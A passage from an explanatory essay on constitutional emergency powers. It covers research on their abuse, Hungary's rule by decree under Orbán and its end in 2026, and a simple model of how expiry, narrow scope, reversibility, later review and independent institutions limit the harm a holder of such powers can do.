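The evidence of abuse is mixed. Governments that declared an emergency were no more likely to act against journalists than governments that didn't. Among autocracies, however, 52% of those with generous emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 16% of those with limited ones. Bjørnskov and Voigt found in earlier research on natural disasters that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, even after adjusting for the number of people affected. In *Emergencies* (2022), they think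 the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. But countries with weak public services might both adopt broad emergency powers and lose more people in a disaster.

Governments also break the limits on emergency power. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classifies 115 of 853 declarations, about 13%, as unlawful. Autocracies were more likely than democracies to break the rules. Unlawful emergencies were also more common where a second chamber had to approve the declaration, so requiring an extra approval may not make people safer.

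The pandemic reversed the first of these findings. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) finds that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies. The risk was also higher in countries with stronger rule of law and in those with more permissive emergency rules. One possible reason is that autocrats could already restrict people without declaring an emergency, while democratic leaders had to stretch their powers to act quickly.

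These studies are observational, and countries that adopt strict limits may simply have more restrained politicians. According to an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, there is no strong sign that constitutional safeguards prevent abuse. Mexico has strong safeguards and had declared an emergency only once, in 1942, but other countries have had almost permanent emergencies despite theirs.

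### Hungary's emergencies

Hungary's 2011 constitution scores 0.71 on Bjørnskov and Voigt's index, more than twice the average. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government declared an emergency over Covid-19 in March 2020. Its emergency decrees would have lapsed after 15 days unless parliament extended them. On 30 March, parliament voted by 137 to 53 to let them last until the government declared the emergency over. Parliament could still withdraw its permission, but Orbán's party controlled parliament. The same law set prison terms of up to five years for spreading falsehoods that hindered the response.

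In April the government used a decree to take a Samsung factory's local taxes away from Göd, a town with an opposition mayor. It ended the emergency in June, but parliament made it easier to govern by decree in future health crises. The government declared another emergency in November. In May 2022, shortly before it was due to end, parliament amended the constitution to allow an emergency over a war in a neighbouring country. Orbán immediately declared one because of the war in Ukraine.

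Erkul Dayanc's *Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war* (2026) reports that Hungary's government issued more than 170 decrees connected with the war in Ukraine. The emergency ended on 14 May 2026, a month after Péter Magyar's party defeated Orbán in an election. According to Kurir's *MAĐAR UKINUO VANREDNO STANJE KOJE JE UVELA ORBANOVA VLADA*, the law that ended the emergency also moved some emergency measures into ordinary law, including wider police powers.

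Posner and Vermeule could point out that an election ended rule by decree when the legal time limits hadn't. But this check depended on the election taking place, and voters had re-elected Orbán in 2022. Magyar's new government also kept some emergency powers by extending a separate migration emergency, in place since 2016, until 31 December 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) argues that the conditions that could justify it no longer exist.

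Ackerman's rule might have worked sooner. Orbán's side won 72% of the votes cast in March 2020, enough for a 70% requirement but not for an 80% one. Once the requirement reached 80%, the government would have had to win over some of its opponents or let its powers lapse.

### Substitutes for watching the holder

A grantor who can't watch the holder of emergency power during an emergency can still limit the harm the holder does. Suppose good use of the power is worth 20 units, a bad holder does 10 units of harm a month, and refusing the grant is worth 0. The table shows how reliable the holder has to be for the grant to be worthwhile as the grantor adds limits.

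| Limits | Harm from a bad holder | Reliability needed |
|---|---|---|
| None, and he stays for five years | 600 | 97% |
| The power expires after six months | 60 | 75% |
| A narrow task also cuts the monthly harm to 4 | 24 | 55% |
| Others can also undo half the harm afterwards | 12 | 38% |
| All three, but a bad holder has a 10% chance of ignoring them and staying for five years | 71 | 78% |

**Narrow scope** works best when other people can easily tell whether an act belongs to the task. Capitolinus clearly didn't need to raise an army to hammer in a nail, but almost anything could count as part of Sulla's task of rebuilding the state. The limit is failing when the holder takes measures he would have wanted without the emergency. Göd's taxes are an example, since the government had a reason to weaken an opposition town even without the virus. The task can also be defined too narrowly,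 as when a trustee can't save the cattle because he may only buy sandbags.

**Automatic expiry** ends emergency powers without anyone having to prove abuse. It fails when renewal becomes routine. The 1933 law that let Hitler's government legislate without parliament was due to expire after four years, but a parliament he controlled renewed it. A grantor should be suspicious if the holder asks for more time without new evidence, or if the reason changes while the powers stay the same, as in Hungary. Bjørnskov and Voigt recommend that any law passed under an emergency lapse when the emergency ends, unless parliament passes it again in the ordinary way.

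**Reversibility** means choosing measures that others can undo. The trustee could rent higher ground for the cattle instead of selling them, and a government could borrow a factory instead of confiscating it. But in some emergencies the only options are permanent, and people can get used to temporary measures. The warning sign is that the holder of the power picks a permanent measure when a temporary one would have worked as well.

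Reviewing the use of emergency power afterwards can deter a self-interested holder of that power and may also help his victims. In 1864 a military commission sentenced Lambdin Milligan, a civilian in Indiana, to death. The Supreme Court ruled in 1866, after the Civil War had ended, that the commission had no authority to try him while the ordinary courts were open. The ruling helped Milligan because he had not been executed. Review can also fail because judges defer to the executive, as the Court did in 1944 when it upheld Fred Korematsu's conviction for defying an order that excluded Japanese Americans from part of the West Coast.

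Review is failing if the holder of emergency power stops keeping records, chooses his own investigators or, like Sulla, seeks immunity. Fear of review can make an honest holder hesitate, so the reviewers should judge him by what he could have known at the time. For example, the trustee shouldn't have to pay for the trucks just because the river stopped rising an hour after he hired them.

**Forces the holder doesn't command** make the other limits harder to ignore. In the table, a 10% chance of defiance raises the reliability needed from 38% to 78%. The family can keep the child's money in a bank that won't release more than £5,000 until the accountant signs. A country needs soldiers, police and treasury officials who will stop obeying the holder when his term ends. They may keep obeying him if they owe him their jobs, as Sulla's and Caesar's soldiers owed their generals their land. The country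 should worry as soon as he starts replacing commanders with friends or creates an armed unit that answers only to him, because it may be too late to stop him once his term has run out.
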